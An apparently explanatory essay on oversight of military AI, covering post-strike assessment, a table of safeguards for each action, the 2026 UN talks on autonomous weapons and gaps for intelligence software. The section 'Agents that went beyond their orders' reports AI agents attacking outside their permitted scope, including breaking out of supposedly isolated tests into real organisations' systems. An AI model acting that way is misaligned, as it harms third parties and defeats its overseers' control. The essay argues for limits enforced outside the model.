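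Assessing strikes afterwards shows whether the other safeguards are working, as long as the army counts the cases it cannot resolve. Suppose investigators confirm that 30 of 100 strikes were correct and 10 were wrong, but cannot establish whom the other 60 killed. The true share of wrong strikes could be anywhere from 10 to 70 per cent. An army that treats silence on the radio as success would report 10 per cent. Better figures require drones, interviews, sometimes visits to dangerous places, and staff whose careers do not depend on a good result.

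### Agents that went beyond their orders

All these limits work only if the system stays inside them, and in 2026 several AI agents went outside theirs. OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July during a test that was supposed to be isolated. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests with faulty settings. In September the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, an OpenAI model with some of its safeguards switched off sometimes attacked targets outside its permitted scope without being asked to.

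These cases reveal little about a narrow system. A speech recogniser connected to a fixed rule has no tools for getting around the rule. The main danger in the village is that such a system follows its orders exactly but acts on a sentence nobody said.

The incidents matter more if an army gives a language-model agent several tools and a goal, as some soldiers want to do. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents from US Army Cyber Command about an early-stage program for agents that would find their own way through an adversary's computer systems and "neutralize" targets there. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, called such a mandate incredibly dangerous, partly because, he said, AI systems have knowingly attacked unintended targets. An agent that can search an enemy's network could also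 look for a route to a weapon, and its designers may have forgotten to close one.

Oversight should enforce limits outside the model. A separate flight computer that rejects any coordinates beyond the map square is a stronger limit than an instruction to stay inside it. A transcription program that should never launch anything should have no connection to the munition. Blycha and colleagues argue from civil law that, after so many published incidents, anyone who deploys an agent ought to know that it may exceed its instructions, and can't excuse the harm by calling the particular act unpredictable. A commander would find it similarly hard to claim surprise.

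### How much is enough for each action

An army does not need every safeguard for every action. The table below suggests a minimum for each.

| Action | Safeguards | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Alert the patrol | Tests on local speech; a label marking the warning as machine inference; a count of false alarms | Listens to the recording afterwards |
| Turn a camera | The same, with a limit on how long one alert can occupy it | Can take the camera back |
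| Jam | The same tests and records; a list of emergency frequencies the system may not touch; an automatic stop after, say, 30 seconds | Decides whether to continue; on a ceasefire line, approves it first |
| Strike an air-defence radar where there are no civilians | Limits on area, time, type and number; tests with decoys; a safe default; records and assessment | Signs the order and can abort |
| Strike someone because of what the system overheard | All of the above, and confirmation by a different kind of sensor | Hears the recording with a linguist and approves this strike |

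Synthetic voices belong near the bottom of the table, even though using them involves no force. A person should approve each false message and consider who else might hear it.

People from all three camps could accept most of the table. Automatic warnings protect the patrol without anyone having to decide whether the speaker may be killed. All three camps also have a reason to reject an automatic strike on the village handset. Those who want a person to approve every attack reject it on principle. Defenders of advance authorisation should reject it because the description "any handset whose user directs fire" does not reliably identify lawful targets, and critics of military surveillance should reject it because the evidence is poor.

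They would still disagree about striking the radar. The strictest critics want a person to approve that strike too, while the ICRC (2026) would probably allow it without that approval, within its proposed limits. If tests showed that software almost never misread orders, many defenders of advance authorisation would let it strike the speaker, but the ICRC and anyone persuaded by the dignity argument would still object.

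Critics of surveillance object that an army could install every safeguard in the table and still record a whole population, jail people for angry remarks, or decide that 15 civilian deaths are acceptable for each junior fighter. Preventing those practices requires limits on collection and on the harm commanders may accept, which labels and abort buttons do not provide.

### What the UN talks produced

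Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. On 4 September 2026 the treaty's 128 parties agreed on basic elements for defining such weapons and their use, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026).

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by Aurel Sari on EJIL:Talk!, explains that the definition covers weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In a United Nations transcript of the closing session, the chair says the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its designers intended. Transcription software that a contractor had wired to a munition would therefore count as part of an autonomous weapon. On a literal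 reading, so would a village system with an automatic mode, even on a night when the officer approved each strike herself. The chair also distinguishes between a particular formation that soldiers have selected and a class of targets from which the system chooses. An order covering "any handset whose user directs fire" describes a class, so the commander's signature would not take the system outside the definition.

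The agreed elements require human judgement and control, and include measures to reduce risk and preserve accountability. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability would matter greatly to anyone investigating why the munition hit the villager's house.

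States also disagree about what they accepted. Turkey said it did not read the references to human control as requiring constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, Russia said that each state should choose its own methods of control and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute.

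The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. States agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The experts may recommend whether it should be a binding protocol (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. But the treaty's parties decide by consensus, so a few military powers can block what most of the others want.

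### Systems that only gather intelligence

Even if the September text were binding, it would leave out most software that only records, translates and recommends. If a person has to intervene before anyone can fire, the software and weapon together cannot engage a target by themselves, so they fall outside the definition. Lavender would fall outside it for this reason. A jammer that cannot kill anyone is also excluded.

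The boundary is less clear when the software supplies data to a weapon that can attack by itself. Sari notes that earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" components, which suggested parts that the weapon needed to work. The new wording is looser, so in a network where one sensor detects a target, a program analyses the data and a weapon attacks, each component may count as part of the weapon because it can contribute. States might then have to give intelligence software the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. Sari says it is unclear whether states intended this, and the chair thought the change made no substantial difference.

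The campaigners' definition has the same gap. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations describe autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets through sensor processing instead of human input. Human Rights Watch also supports a moratorium on AI-based targeting, which would close most of that gap.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is broader and covers military AI in general, including software that only interprets intercepts. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not Russia or China. States that endorse it say that their armed forces should test military AI systems for well-defined uses, train staff to understand the systems' limits and guard against automation bias, keep methods and data sources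 auditable, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures include several of the safeguards for the village. But the declaration is not legally binding, sets no error rates and provides for no inspections. It may also not cover a civilian intelligence agency that supplies an army with targets.

National rules could fill the gap, but Directive 3000.09 deals with weapons, and the United States reportedly has no common standard for verifying AI-generated information. Intelligence experts told CNN, according to Hindustan Times, that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards. An army unit could send a transcript with its labels and second candidate to an agency that uses neither, and the agency could drop both and give the officer a finished report that an observer has ordered mortar fire.
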